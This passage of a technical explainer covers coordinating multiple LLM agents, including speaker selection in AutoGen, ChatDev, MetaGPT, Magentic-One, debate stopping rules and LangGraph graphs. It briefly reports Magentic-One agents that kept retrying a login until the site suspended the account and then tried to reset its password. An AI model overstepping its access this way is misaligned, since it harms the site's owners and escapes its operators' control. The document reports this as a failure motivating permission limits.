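With three or more agents, replying to the sender no longer determines who speaks next. AutoGen's group chat adds a manager that repeatedly picks a speaker, waits for that agent's message and sends it to all the others. To pick a speaker, the manager gives a language model the conversation and the agents' roles and asks which agent should speak next.

All the agents in a group chat read the same messages and differ only in their role prompts and tools. In an invented example, a shop wants to know what share of its 1,250 March orders it refunded. It provides a file of refunds, and only the coder agent can run code.

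| Message | Sender | Earlier messages it has read | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | none | Asks for one sentence giving the share of orders refunded |
| 2 | Coder | 1 | Counts 60 rows in the file and reports 4.8% |
| 3 | Critic | 1–2 | Objects that one order can have several refunds, and asks for a count of orders |
| 4 | Coder | 1–3 | Finds 50 separate orders and reports 4.0% |
| 5 | Writer | 1–4 | Writes that the shop refunded 4.0% of its March orders |
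| 6 | Critic | 1–5 | Approves the sentence |

The chat can go wrong after message 3. Suppose the manager picks the writer because the chat already has a figure and seems to need only the sentence. The writer has read the objection but can't recount the orders, so it assumes a few rows are repeats and writes 4.5%. The critic approves the lower figure because it seems to answer its objection. The user receives an invented number that three agents appear to have checked.

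A fixed speaking order needs no model call to choose the next speaker, and it makes runs easy to compare. But if the order is always coder, critic, writer, the writer speaks right after the critic even when the coder has something to fix. A fixed order works best when the developer knows the steps in advance.

Random order takes just as little compute but is a poor choice when each step depends on the last. After message 3, the coder would have only a one-in-three chance of speaking next, or one in two if no agent may speak twice in a row.

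A model can choose the next speaker based on what has just happened, but each choice takes another call that processes the conversation so far. The chance of at least one wrong choice also grows with each turn. If the manager is right 90% of the time, it makes all five choices in the example correctly in $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of runs. A developer can reduce this risk with a rule that sends every objection back to the agent whose work it concerns, and let the model choose only in the remaining cases.

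Wu and colleagues tested two ways for a model to choose the next speaker in a group of a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. In one version, the manager chose the speaker with a role-play prompt. In the other, its prompt listed the roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task. They compared both versions with a pair made up of an assistant and a user proxy on 12 tasks. They did not test a random or fixed speaking order for the group.

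| | Two agents | Group, role-play prompt | Group, task-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Tasks solved, GPT-4 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Model calls per task, GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Model calls per task, GPT-4 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Failures to stop, GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures to stop, GPT-4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the role-play prompt led to more successes, fewer calls and fewer failures to stop than the task-based prompt. But in their own figures, the task-based prompt used fewer calls and neither version failed to stop. The lead in tasks solved is weak evidence. With GPT-4, the role-play version solved eleven tasks and the task-based version eight. Even if the eleven included all eight, a difference that one-sided would arise by chance one time in four. The clearest difference is that the two-agent chat often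 failed to stop properly. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it solved eight tasks but failed to stop properly on nine, including at least five of those it solved.

### Scripts modelled on a software firm

If the steps are predictable, the developer can write them into the program so that no model has to choose the next speaker. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) follows a software firm's stages of work: designing a program, writing the code, completing it, reviewing it and testing it. Each stage is a conversation between two agents with prompts based on CAMEL's. In the review stage, for example, a reviewer requests changes and a programmer makes them.

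When the two agents agree, ChatDev passes only their result to the next stage, so the programmer gets the design without the discussion behind it. This keeps prompts short but can hide the reasons for a decision. An agent may also ask for details before it answers, such as the exact name of a missing library. Without these questions, ChatDev's overall quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.309.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of the conversation with documents. A product manager writes the requirements, and an architect turns them into a list of files and interfaces. A project manager divides the work, an engineer writes the code, and a quality engineer writes tests. Each agent publishes its documents in a shared pool and subscribes to the kinds it needs. It starts when all the documents it depends on have arrived. For example, the architect waits for the requirements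 but can ignore test reports.

The engineer also runs its code and can try up to three times to fix it. This raised the share of tasks solved on the first submission by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. A single agent could use the same feedback, so these gains don't depend on simulating a firm.

Both teams found that roles helped. When Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from all prompts, the share of ChatDev's programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. But a role description can contain useful instructions. A programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built them, while one without that description wrote only command-line programs. In Hong and colleagues' role experiment, an engineer working alone scored 1 out of 4 for how well the software ran. Adding the product manager, architect and project manager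 raised the score to 4 and the cost from $0.92 to $1.39. Neither team tested a single agent that had to write the same documents before coding.

The two papers also compare the systems with each other and reach opposite results:

| Measure | Reported by | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the software runs (1–4) | Hong and colleagues | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Tokens per line of code | Hong and colleagues | 249 | 124 |
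| Share of programs that run | Qian and colleagues | 88.0% | 41.5% |
| Tokens per line of code | Qian and colleagues | 159 | 191 |
| Share of human comparisons won | Qian and colleagues | 88.0% | 7.9% |

Even tokens per line, which involves no judgment, favors whichever system the paper introduces. It is a poor measure of efficiency because a system can improve its score by writing longer programs.

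Hong and colleagues used seven tasks from their own collection of 70, while Qian and colleagues used their own set of 1,200 software descriptions and ran both systems on GPT-3.5. A weaker model may have more trouble with MetaGPT's long documents, which could explain part of the reversal. Qian and colleagues' automatic scores measure whether a program runs, has no unfinished parts and resembles the request in wording, but a program can score well on all three and still do the wrong thing. These conflicting results don't settle whether documents or conversations work better. Qian and colleagues recommend such systems for prototypes rather than complex real-world software.

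### An orchestrator that keeps records

A script can't list the steps for a request nobody has seen before, such as finding supermarkets near a Chicago park that sell ready-to-eat salads for under $15. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible team for such tasks. An orchestrator directs four agents. One browses the web, one reads files, one writes code, and the fourth, which contains no language model, runs the code.

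Magentic-One's roles are based on tools rather than job titles. A researcher agent and an analyst agent might both need a web browser, while Magentic-One needs only one agent that can use it. Fourney and colleagues think this makes agents easier to reuse, but they didn't test this design against a team organized by job.

The orchestrator keeps two written records, which it updates as the work goes on. The *task ledger* lists the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up or work out, and educated guesses. It also contains a plan. The *progress ledger* holds the answers to five questions that the orchestrator asks itself before each step:

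- Is the task complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

The last question requires the orchestrator to write an instruction as well as choose a speaker. In the refund example, it would have to write something like "count the separate orders in the file", which makes it harder to overlook that the job needs the coder.

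Whenever the orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. If the count goes above two, it considers what went wrong, revises the facts and the plan, and clears the other agents' histories before they start again. This removes misleading messages but also loses anything useful that the orchestrator didn't record. *AgentX* (2025) explains that within an attempt, each agent reads the facts and the plan, then passes on its reflections about what its tools returned, not its full history.

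Using the 2024 models GPT-4o and o1-preview, Magentic-One scored 38.0% on GAIA, a test whose questions require web browsing, files or code. The leading system at the time scored 40.5%, which is statistically comparable, and people scored 92%. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with AutoGen's ordinary group chat manager, performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. This must be a relative drop, since a fall of 31 percentage points would have left a score close to zero.

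This is good evidence that choosing a speaker isn't enough for such tasks. But the replacement removed the plan, both ledgers, the loop checks and the explicit instructions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. It also didn't include a single-agent comparison with the same tools and record-keeping.

The ledgers didn't prevent the failures they were meant to catch. When GPT-4o analyzed the team's logs, the most common problem it found was agents repeating unproductive actions, followed by agents accepting results without enough checks. In one case during development, a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then attempted to reset its password. An orchestrator can classify such attempts as progress, so permissions have to limit what agents may do.

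With all this supervision, a task takes dozens of model calls and may cost several dollars and last tens of minutes. Fourney and colleagues suggest that the overhead is worthwhile mainly on harder tasks. Their results on AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web questions, fit this, but on GAIA, Magentic-One narrowly beat the leading system on the easiest questions and trailed it on the two harder levels.

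*MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a newer system for mathematical research, keeps a stricter record in a ledger that gives every task a number, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that each unfinished task has an owner. This check can catch a task the orchestrator has overlooked, but it can't verify that a finished task has the right answer.

### From AutoGen to Agent Framework

Tutorials and papers about AutoGen may describe quite different software, depending on the version they cover. After the first release in fall 2023, users asked for agents that were easier to reuse, debug and run at scale. Gagan Bansal says in a talk on the Microsoft Research page for Wu and colleagues' paper that the team responded by rebuilding AutoGen around the *actor model*, in which separate units do work and exchange messages. Microsoft previewed the new version, 0.4, in fall 2024 and released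 it in full in January 2025.

In version 0.4, a runtime delivers the messages, and agents respond when one arrives. The agents can run in separate processes and be written in different programming languages. AgentChat, a simpler layer on top, keeps the group chat and the ready-made assistant.

In November 2024, some of AutoGen's original developers, including Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, continued the older 0.2 design in a separate open-source project called AG2. Code written for that design needs changes to run on AutoGen 0.4.

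On October 1, 2025, Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent Framework, which combines AutoGen's ways of coordinating agents with Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for connecting models to business software. Microsoft (2026) called the framework the successor to both when it published the release candidate on February 19, 2026. With version 1.0, released later in 2026, Microsoft committed to stable programming interfaces and long-term support. Besides agents, the framework has workflows, in which a graph determines the route between steps.

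*What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Taylor, 2026), a post dated September 24, describes recent additions for user interfaces, memory that lasts beyond one conversation, and recovery of interrupted work. Agent Framework is therefore the better choice for a new project with Microsoft's tools, while AG2 is closer to the original code for rerunning the 2023 experiments.

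## Deciding what agents tell each other and when they stop

In a group chat, every agent reads everything the others have written. This is easy to program, but each new message lengthens the input to every later model call, and agents have to find the information they need in a growing transcript. Motger and colleagues found that debates also mostly pass on answers word for word.

### Five ways to pass on information

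Suppose agents exchange ten messages of 300 tokens each, and each agent reads the full transcript before it writes. The agent writing the second message reads one earlier message, and the agent writing the tenth reads nine. Over all ten turns, this adds up to 45 messages, or 13,500 tokens. The table compares this total with those for four shorter formats. The counts exclude role prompts and the task itself.

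| Format | What the next agent reads | Tokens read | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | every earlier message | 13,500 | nothing, but a key line may go unnoticed |
| Last message only | the previous message | 2,700 | anything its author didn't repeat |
| Summary | 100 tokens, rewritten after each message | 4,400, including the summarizer's reading | reasons and minority objections |
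| Shared pool | the kinds of document it subscribes to | 4,500 if that is a third of them | facts in documents it doesn't subscribe to |
| Typed fields | every earlier message as a 60-token record | 2,700 | anything that has no field |

In the refund example, the coder corrected its count from 60 refunds to 50 separate orders. If agents read only the last message, the critic checking the final sentence sees 4.0% and can't tell whether it refers to refunds or orders. A summary such as "refund share corrected to 4.0%" also leaves this unclear. A field for the unit counted would fix the problem, but only if the developer foresaw that the unit would matter.

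A *typed field* is a named slot that accepts only certain values, so a program can use it without interpreting prose. In the debate method *iMAD* (2025), the judge fills in four fields after each round: whether it has a preference, which side it supports, its reason, and an answer from the list of options. Because a model writes from left to right, the judge names a side before it writes its reason. Unless it has already reasoned elsewhere, the reason can only justify that choice, so putting the reason first is safer.

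Rigid formats may also lower accuracy. One MALLM response style made agents withhold their solutions, and its accuracy was low. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the style's strict structure, but the withholding itself may be the cause. An agent can avoid the risk of a rigid format by reasoning freely first and filling in the fields at the end.

Two public protocols standardize how agents exchange messages with tools and with each other. In the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, a server lists the name, description and accepted inputs of each of its tools, and the program running the model calls them all in the same way. In Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, an agent publishes a card with its skills and address, and other agents can send it tasks, follow their progress and collect the results. Both protocols save developers from writing a new connection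 for every pair of components. Developers still have to decide what the messages contain, such as whether an agent that reviews code receives the coding agent's whole log or a single number.

### Four discussion formats against one model

Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, compared MALLM's four discussion formats, using three Llama 3 70B agents, each cast as an expert suited to the question:

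- In *memory*, agents speak in turn and read everything.
- In *relay*, agents speak in turn but read only the message before their own.
- In *report*, a central agent speaks and the other two reply to it without reading each other.
- In *debate*, a central agent speaks, and then the other two send each other two messages each.

A discussion ended when all three agents agreed. After five turns, a majority was enough to end it, and after seven turns, the program took the latest draft. The baseline was a single Llama 3 70B model that reasoned step by step.

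| Task (measure) | One model | Memory | Relay | Report | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (accuracy) | 56.9 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Ethical questions (accuracy) | 80.7 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| Finding answers in a text (F1) | 49.3 | 46.5 | 47.4 | 45.3 | 45.4 |
| One-sentence summaries (ROUGE-L) | 20.7 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| Paraphrases (ROUGE-L) | 41.2 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 36.5 |
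| Translation (BLEU) | 36.6 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 30.0 |
| Messages per discussion | – | 4.79 | 7.00 | 5.23 | 7.58 |

F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU measure overlap with a reference answer or text. Discussion helped on only two of the six tasks, the two with a fixed list of answers. The gains may come from extra computation, because every discussion used at least three calls and Becker did not include a majority vote for comparison.

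The format affected efficiency more than quality. Becker recommends the memory format, in which all agents read every message, because it is faster: relay agents needed 46% more messages to agree. But relay can use fewer input tokens, since its agents read only one message per call. In total, agents read about six messages in an average relay discussion and at least nine in a memory discussion.

Becker also split the translation results by length of discussion. When agents agreed in the first turn, they scored 34.8, and the single model scored 38.1 on the same sentences. When agents took two or three turns, they scored 23.8, while the single model still scored 38.1. The sentences that took longer were evidently no harder for the single model, so the extra turns are a likely cause of the drop. Agents often ended up offering several translations instead of one.

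On StrategyQA questions that took four or more turns, the agents scored 69.1% and the single model 44.6%, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. On ethical questions that took as many turns, the agents scored 47.1% and the single model 76.5%. Becker calls the second result an "alignment collapse", but it may rest on very few questions, since the percentages would match 8 and 13 correct answers out of 17.

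### Problem drift

Becker's name for a discussion that moves away from its task and gives worse answers is *problem drift*. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, measured it by making three Llama 3.1 70B agents talk for seven turns, with a vote after each. If $M_r$ is the score of the answer after turn $r$, the changes from turn to turn add up to

$$\sum_{r=2}^{7} (M_r - M_{r-1}) = M_7 - M_1$$

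A negative total means that the group would have done better to stop after the first turn. On all ten tasks, more discussions got worse than got better. On the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, where getting worse means replacing a right answer with a wrong one, 8.7% got worse and 4.0% got better. On translation, the figures were 69.9% and 13.2%, but those overstate the harm because almost any rewording changes the translation score.

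Eight people then read excerpts from 170 drifting discussions. The most common problem was a lack of progress (60 discussions), followed by poor feedback (45) and a lack of clarity (43). Agents that had already agreed often kept proposing small changes, some of which were harmful.

Drift is hard to detect without knowing the right answer. A model that compared each turn's answer with the previous one caught 57% of the drift on MMLU-Pro, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. When the program redid the turns that set off an alarm, the average loss over seven turns shrank from 4.65 to 2.59 percentage points. Stopping after the first turn would have avoided the entire loss and saved six turns.

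### Fixed rounds and agreement

With a fixed number of rounds, the cost is predictable and runs are easy to compare, but agents keep talking after they have agreed. In the seven-turn discussions, agents first agreed within two turns 99% of the time.

The obvious alternative is to stop when all agents agree, but agreement is only as informative as the agents are independent. Suppose that three agents each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If they answer independently, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and all three are wrong with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. A unanimous answer is then right with probability

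$$\frac{0.343}{0.343 + 0.027} = 0.927$$

Now suppose that half the time all three merely repeat one draw, because they share a misreading or follow the first speaker. The probability falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.343 + 0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.370 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{0.5215}{0.685} = 0.761$$

The agents also agree more often, on 68.5% of questions instead of 37.0%. The rule therefore stops on a wrong answer for 16.4% of all questions, up from 2.7%. Agents become less independent as they read one another's messages, so the best time to check for agreement is before they exchange any.

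### A judge, an end phrase or a test

A judge can end a discussion that would never reach agreement, and can side with a correct minority. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) presents a model trained to decide after each round whether the debate should continue, and to pick the final answer when it stops. With Llama 3.1 8B agents, it averaged 57.3% over five benchmarks. The average was 52.3% when the trained model only chose the stopping point and a vote picked the answer, and 51.9% when it only picked the answer after a fixed three rounds. An untrained model that did both jobs averaged 52.7%. Better timing therefore helped little unless the trained model also picked the answer.

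An agreed end phrase takes less computation, since an agent already in the conversation writes it. In an example from *Termination*, a page of Microsoft's AutoGen documentation, one agent writes a haiku and a critic replies with APPROVE once the writer has addressed its feedback. The critic miscounts the line "Gentle rain whispers" as four syllables instead of five, the writer replaces the line, and the critic approves. The phrase shows that the critic is satisfied, which is weak evidence that the work is right.

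A program that searches for the phrase may also find it in a sentence such as "I can't APPROVE this yet". In a safer version on Microsoft's page, the run ends only when the critic calls a tool named `approve`.

An external test, such as a software test suite, does not depend on any agent's opinion, but the agents must not be able to edit it. It can still accept wrong answers if their errors are in something it doesn't check. Suppose each attempt is right 30% of the time, and the test accepts every right attempt and 10% of wrong ones. If the agents try until the test accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07) = 0.81$. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise that figure, but a better test would.

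### Limits, and how AutoGen combines conditions

All these rules can fail to trigger, so every system also needs a limit on messages, tokens or time. AutoGen's AgentChat layer has eleven built-in termination conditions:

| What ends the run | Conditions |
|---|---|
| A limit on messages, tokens or seconds | `MaxMessageTermination`, `TokenUsageTermination`, `TimeoutTermination` |
| A given phrase, any plain text message, or a special stop message | `TextMentionTermination`, `TextMessageTermination`, `StopMessageTermination` |
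| A reply from a given agent, a handover to a given target, or the use of a given tool | `SourceMatchTermination`, `HandoffTermination`, `FunctionCallTermination` |
| A test that the developer writes | `FunctionalTermination` |
| A signal from outside, such as a stop button | `ExternalTermination` |

Developers combine stopping conditions with OR, written `|`, and AND, written `&`. Joining a ten-message limit and the word APPROVE with OR stops the run at whichever comes first. Joining them with AND stops it only when both conditions are met, so a critic that never approves can keep the run going far past ten messages. A limit should therefore always be joined with OR. AND is useful for requiring two signs of success, such as an approval and a passed test, but the developer should check that both refer to the same version of the work.

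The limits are less strict than their names suggest. The message limit counts the user's task, so a limit of three allows only two replies. By default it excludes agents' internal events, according to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, so one counted message can involve many tool calls. In a group chat, AutoGen checks the conditions only after an agent finishes responding, so a 60-second limit won't interrupt a ten-minute tool call.

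### Skipping the debate

If the first answer is probably right, the cheapest decision is not to start a debate. Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Only When Necessary*, do this in three steps:

1. One agent answers. Its confidence is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A model that doesn't reveal probabilities states a confidence score instead.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, the program returns the answer.
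3. Otherwise, two more agents answer. All three then revise their answers after reading the other two with their confidence scores, and a vote decides.

A debate takes six calls, so if a share $d$ of questions goes to debate, the average is $1 + 5d$ calls per question. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of calls in brackets for selective debate.

| Model | MuSR: one answer | Always debate | Selective | StrategyQA: one answer | Always debate | Selective |
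|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.95 | 44.56 | 45.51 (1.50) | 70.74 | 70.08 | 71.18 (2.53) |
| Ministral 8B | 51.06 | 48.54 | 53.71 (1.48) | 67.69 | 70.74 | 68.12 (3.16) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.75 | 57.32 | 57.09 (1.80) | 78.17 | 79.04 | 80.79 (1.92) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.33 | 57.28 | 57.80 (1.02) | 80.35 | 80.35 | 82.53 (1.07) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.80 | 58.69 | 59.39 (1.28) | 78.40 | 79.91 | 77.73 (2.64) |

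Selective debate beat constant debate in seven of the ten comparisons and used between a sixth and just over half as many calls. However, it is doubtful that the debates caused the gains in accuracy. On StrategyQA, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.07 calls, so it debated three of the 229 questions, yet it got five more right than with a single answer. At least two of those five must have another cause, possibly a difference in the first prompt.

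The comparison has two other weaknesses. Eo and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so copies of one model start a debate with nearly identical answers. They also seem to have chosen the threshold on the same 229 questions they report results for, because the scores they used to choose it match the reported accuracies. A team that copies the method should first check that confident answers are right more often than less confident ones, then set the threshold on separate questions.

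### Stopping on a statistical signal

Other recent methods decide after every round whether another is worthwhile. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a test that Abraham Wald devised for deciding when a sample is large enough. After round $r$, a judge gives the agents' agreement a score $s_r$ between 0 and 1. From earlier debates, Morandi estimates how likely each score is when the debate ends with a right answer, $f_1$, and with a wrong one, $f_0$. The program then adds up

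$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log \frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

With both target error rates at 5%, the program stops the debate as successful when $\Lambda_R$ reaches $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. A single score that is 20 times as likely in a successful debate as in an unsuccessful one is enough to reach this threshold. If $\Lambda_R$ falls to −2.94, the program stops and reports that the agents have not usefully converged. It also stops after eight rounds, whatever the value of $\Lambda_R$.

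Morandi tested this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agents, on about 200 questions from each of two benchmarks:

| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | Calls | MMLU accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five fixed rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Statistical stopping | 97.0% | 4.06 | 94.2% | 31.96 |

The methods differ in compute by more than the margin of error, but not in accuracy. On GSM8K, nearly every debate stopped after one round. On MMLU, 99.5% ran to the limit, because the judge's scores averaged 0.95 for debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended in a right one. Agreement on a multiple-choice letter did not indicate whether the letter was correct. The simple vote used the least compute on both benchmarks.

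The estimates behind the rule are also fragile, because Morandi fitted them on 40 questions per benchmark. If the models were as accurate on those as on the test questions, they would have got about two wrong on MMLU and probably none or one on GSM8K, which is too few to estimate how failing debates behave.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) bases its stopping rule on the risk of error the user will accept. If the user tolerates acting on a wrong answer in 10% of cases, the method might reserve 2 percentage points for errors in its statistical estimate and 3 for differences between the current debate and the past ones used to judge it. That leaves 5, so the debate stops once a cautious estimate of its reliability reaches 95%. If the estimate never gets that high, the system can pass the question to a person. The 10% limit is guaranteed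 only if the past debates resemble the current one.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, end a debate when its results stop changing. Their agents are judges that evaluate other models' answers. After each round, the method counts how many judges are correct on each question and fits a distribution to these counts. It ends the debate when the largest gap between this round's cumulative distribution and the previous one's (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) is small.

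Hu and colleagues report better accuracy than majority vote, with fewer rounds than a fixed-length debate. But their method, as described, counts correct judges, which requires an answer key. It can help a team choose the number of rounds using test questions, but it can't stop a live debate when the correct answer is unknown. A live system could instead stop when the answers stop changing. That would save calls, though answers can be just as stable when the agents share a mistake.

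### A specification for a small system

If the shop from the refund example wants its refund share every month, two agents are enough, because a template can write the final sentence.

1. *Agents.* A coder and a checker run on different models. Both can run code on read-only copies of the order and refund files.
2. *First answers.* Each agent works alone. The program delivers neither answer until it has both.
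3. *Answer fields, in order.* `method` (at most 80 words, including the unit counted), `script` (a file name), `refunded` and `orders` (whole numbers), `share` (a percentage with one decimal) and `open_points` (a list, possibly empty).
4. *Objection fields, in order.* `evidence` (row numbers or lines of code), `problem` (one sentence) and `request` (one change).
5. *Reading.* Both agents read the task and all earlier messages. They can open each other's scripts but don't receive each other's tool output.
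6. *Invalid messages.* The program returns a message with a missing or invalid field to its author once. A second invalid message in a row ends the run.
7. *Test.* The program reruns the script and compares the results with the fields. It also checks that `orders` matches the number of separate orders in the file, that `refunded` is no larger, and that `share` follows from the two.
8. *Success.* The run ends if the two first answers match and both pass the test. Otherwise, the checker sends objections and the coder sends revised answers in turn, until the checker calls `approve` on an answer that passes the test.
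9. *Deadlock.* The run ends if the coder keeps the same `share` after two objections in a row.
10. *Limits.* The run ends at eight messages, 60,000 tokens or five minutes, whichever comes first. A separate timer enforces the time limit, so that it can interrupt a tool call.
11. *Result.* After a success, the program returns the sentence. After any other ending, it returns no figure and sends both agents' latest messages to a person. It always records which rule ended the run.

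If only the coder counts rows in the March file, its first answer differs from the checker's, and the checker can approve a corrected count in the fifth message. If both agents count rows, they agree on the wrong figure, 4.8%, and the run ends after two messages. The test does not catch the mistake, because 60 is a possible number of orders. To find errors like this, someone has to check a sample of results by hand, including unanimous ones, and compare them with the recorded endings.

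| Stopping rule | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Fixed rounds | Answers stop changing long before the last round, or the last vote is less accurate than the first |
| Agreement | Unanimous answers are wrong about as often as disputed ones |
| Judge's decision | The judge's answers are no more accurate than a vote on the same round |
| End phrase or approval | Agents keep talking after an approval, or a run ends on a message that refuses one |
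| External test | People find errors in answers that passed |
| Limit on messages, tokens or time | Many runs end at the limit, or bills and waiting times exceed it |
| Unchanged answer | The answer stays the same while a valid objection remains open |
| Confidence threshold | Answers that skip the debate are wrong as often as the first answers of those that don't |
| Statistical score | Nearly every run stops at once, or nearly every run reaches the limit |

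## Writing the agents and their routes as a graph

The refund specification is a list in prose, so a developer still has to turn it into a program that calls the right agent at the right time. Developers often write such a program as an *agent graph*, which defines in advance the steps and which steps may follow each one.

### The parts of a graph

A *node* is one unit of work, such as an agent, a tool call or an ordinary function. A *control edge* from one node to another means that the second may run after the first. A *data edge* carries a particular output of one node to a particular input of another. Control and data edges can take different routes. In the refund system, the template that writes the final sentence runs after the checker approves, but the figure it prints comes from the coder.

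Many frameworks replace data edges with *shared state*, a set of named values that every node can read and update. A *condition* on a control edge determines whether the run takes that route. A *loop* is a route back to an earlier node, and it needs an exit condition and a limit. In a *fan-out*, one node starts several others at once. A *join* is a node that waits for their results.

### How LangGraph runs a graph

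LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, based its runtime (the software that executes the graph) on Pregel, a Google algorithm for large parallel computations. The developer first lists the values in the shared state, which LangGraph calls *channels*. By default, a new value overwrites the old one. A developer can instead give a channel a *reducer*, a function that combines old and new values, for example by appending to a list. The runtime then repeats three phases:

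1. *Plan.* It selects the nodes that are due to run, because a channel they depend on has just changed.
2. *Execute.* It runs these nodes in parallel. None of them can see what the others write.
3. *Update.* When all have finished, it applies their writes to the channels.

One pass through the three phases is called a *super-step*. The run ends when no node is due to run or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

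In the earlier check of a company's revenue, a filings agent and a news agent search in parallel, and a third agent compares their results. The `findings` channel has a reducer that appends.

| Point in the run | Nodes that ran | `findings` | Due next |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the input | none | empty | filings, news |
| After super-step 1 | filings, news | $3.9 billion (filings), $4.2 billion (news) | compare |
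| After super-step 2 | compare | unchanged | none |

Even if the filings agent finishes a minute early, the news agent can't read its figure, so the two answers stay independent. However, the comparison can't start until the slower agent is done. The reducer also has to keep both figures, because a channel that overwrites can hold only one, which would leave the third agent with nothing to compare.

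After every super-step, LangGraph can save a *checkpoint*, which is a snapshot of the state and of the nodes due next. The revenue check produces four checkpoints, an empty one at the start and one for each row of the table. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the runtime also saves each node's output as soon as that node finishes. If the news agent times out after the filings agent has succeeded, the resumed run repeats only the news search.

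Checkpoints also let a developer read the state at any point or rerun the graph from there. A rerun repeats every later model call and outside request, so the model may answer differently, and a graph that pays refunds might pay one twice. A developer can also edit the state by hand, but the edit passes through the reducers, so correcting the news figure in `findings` would add a third figure to the list and leave the wrong one in place.

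The safest setting writes each checkpoint before the next super-step starts. A faster setting writes it while the next super-step runs, so a crash may lose a checkpoint. The fastest writes only when the run exits, so a crash mid-run loses all of that run's checkpoints.

### AutoGen's GraphFlow

AutoGen's version, GraphFlow, is an experimental feature in which every node is an agent and edges can be conditional on an agent's message. Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)* advises starting with an ordinary group chat and moving to a graph when agents must act in a strict order or different outcomes need different next steps.

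By default, an agent with several incoming edges waits for all of them, which can block the run if the graph has a loop. Suppose a writer gets its task from a planner and later gets feedback from a critic. If the writer waits for both, it never starts, because the critic has nothing to read until the writer has written. GraphFlow solves this by sorting incoming edges into *activation groups*. If the edges from the planner and the critic are in separate groups, a message from either is enough to start the writer. Within a group, the developer chooses whether the agent waits for all the edges or any one of them.

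GraphFlow's edges control only which agent acts next. Unless the developer adds filters, every agent receives every message. In Microsoft's example, one agent drafts a paragraph and two editors are supposed to revise it independently, one for grammar and one for style. In the printed log, the first editor's prompt has 144 tokens and the second's has 263. The difference is about the length of the first editor's reply (113 tokens), so the second editor evidently received it. The final reviewer then returned the second editor's version almost word for word. A developer who wants independent opinions from GraphFlow therefore has to design the message filters as well as the edges.

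### Graphs in code and graphs in files

In LangGraph and GraphFlow, developers usually build the graph in code, with one line for each node and edge. A *declarative* graph is a data file that a separate program loads and runs, usually written in JSON or YAML, two text formats for structured data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Agent Workflow* that most agent frameworks now use such light descriptions, or plain prompts, instead of the formal workflow languages used in older business software.

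Microsoft's *Declarative Workflows*, a reference for its Agent Framework, recommends defining workflows in files when they follow standard patterns, change often or are edited by non-programmers, and in code when they need complex custom logic. A file is easier to review and compare with its previous version, but it isn't more reliable at runtime, because Agent Framework turns it into the same kind of workflow object that code would produce.

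### A support desk in YAML

Microsoft released version 1.0 of its declarative workflows for Python on July 23, 2026, alongside an already stable version for .NET. The announcement, Microsoft's *Move Agent Orchestration/Workflows out of Code with Agent Framework Declarative Workflows 1.0* (2026), includes a complete file for a support desk. It works as follows:

1. `TriageAgent` reads the customer's request and returns a category, which the workflow stores as `Local.Triage.Category`.
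2. If the category is "Billing", `BillingAgent` takes over.
3. Otherwise, if the category is "Sales", `SalesAgent` takes over.
4. Otherwise, `SupportAgent` takes over.

Suppose a customer writes, "I returned the shoes two weeks ago and still don't have my money." The triage agent reasonably labels this "Refund".

| Action | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `triage` | The agent returns a category | "Refund" |
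| First condition | Is "Refund" equal to "Billing"? | No |
| Second condition | Is "Refund" equal to "Sales"? | No |
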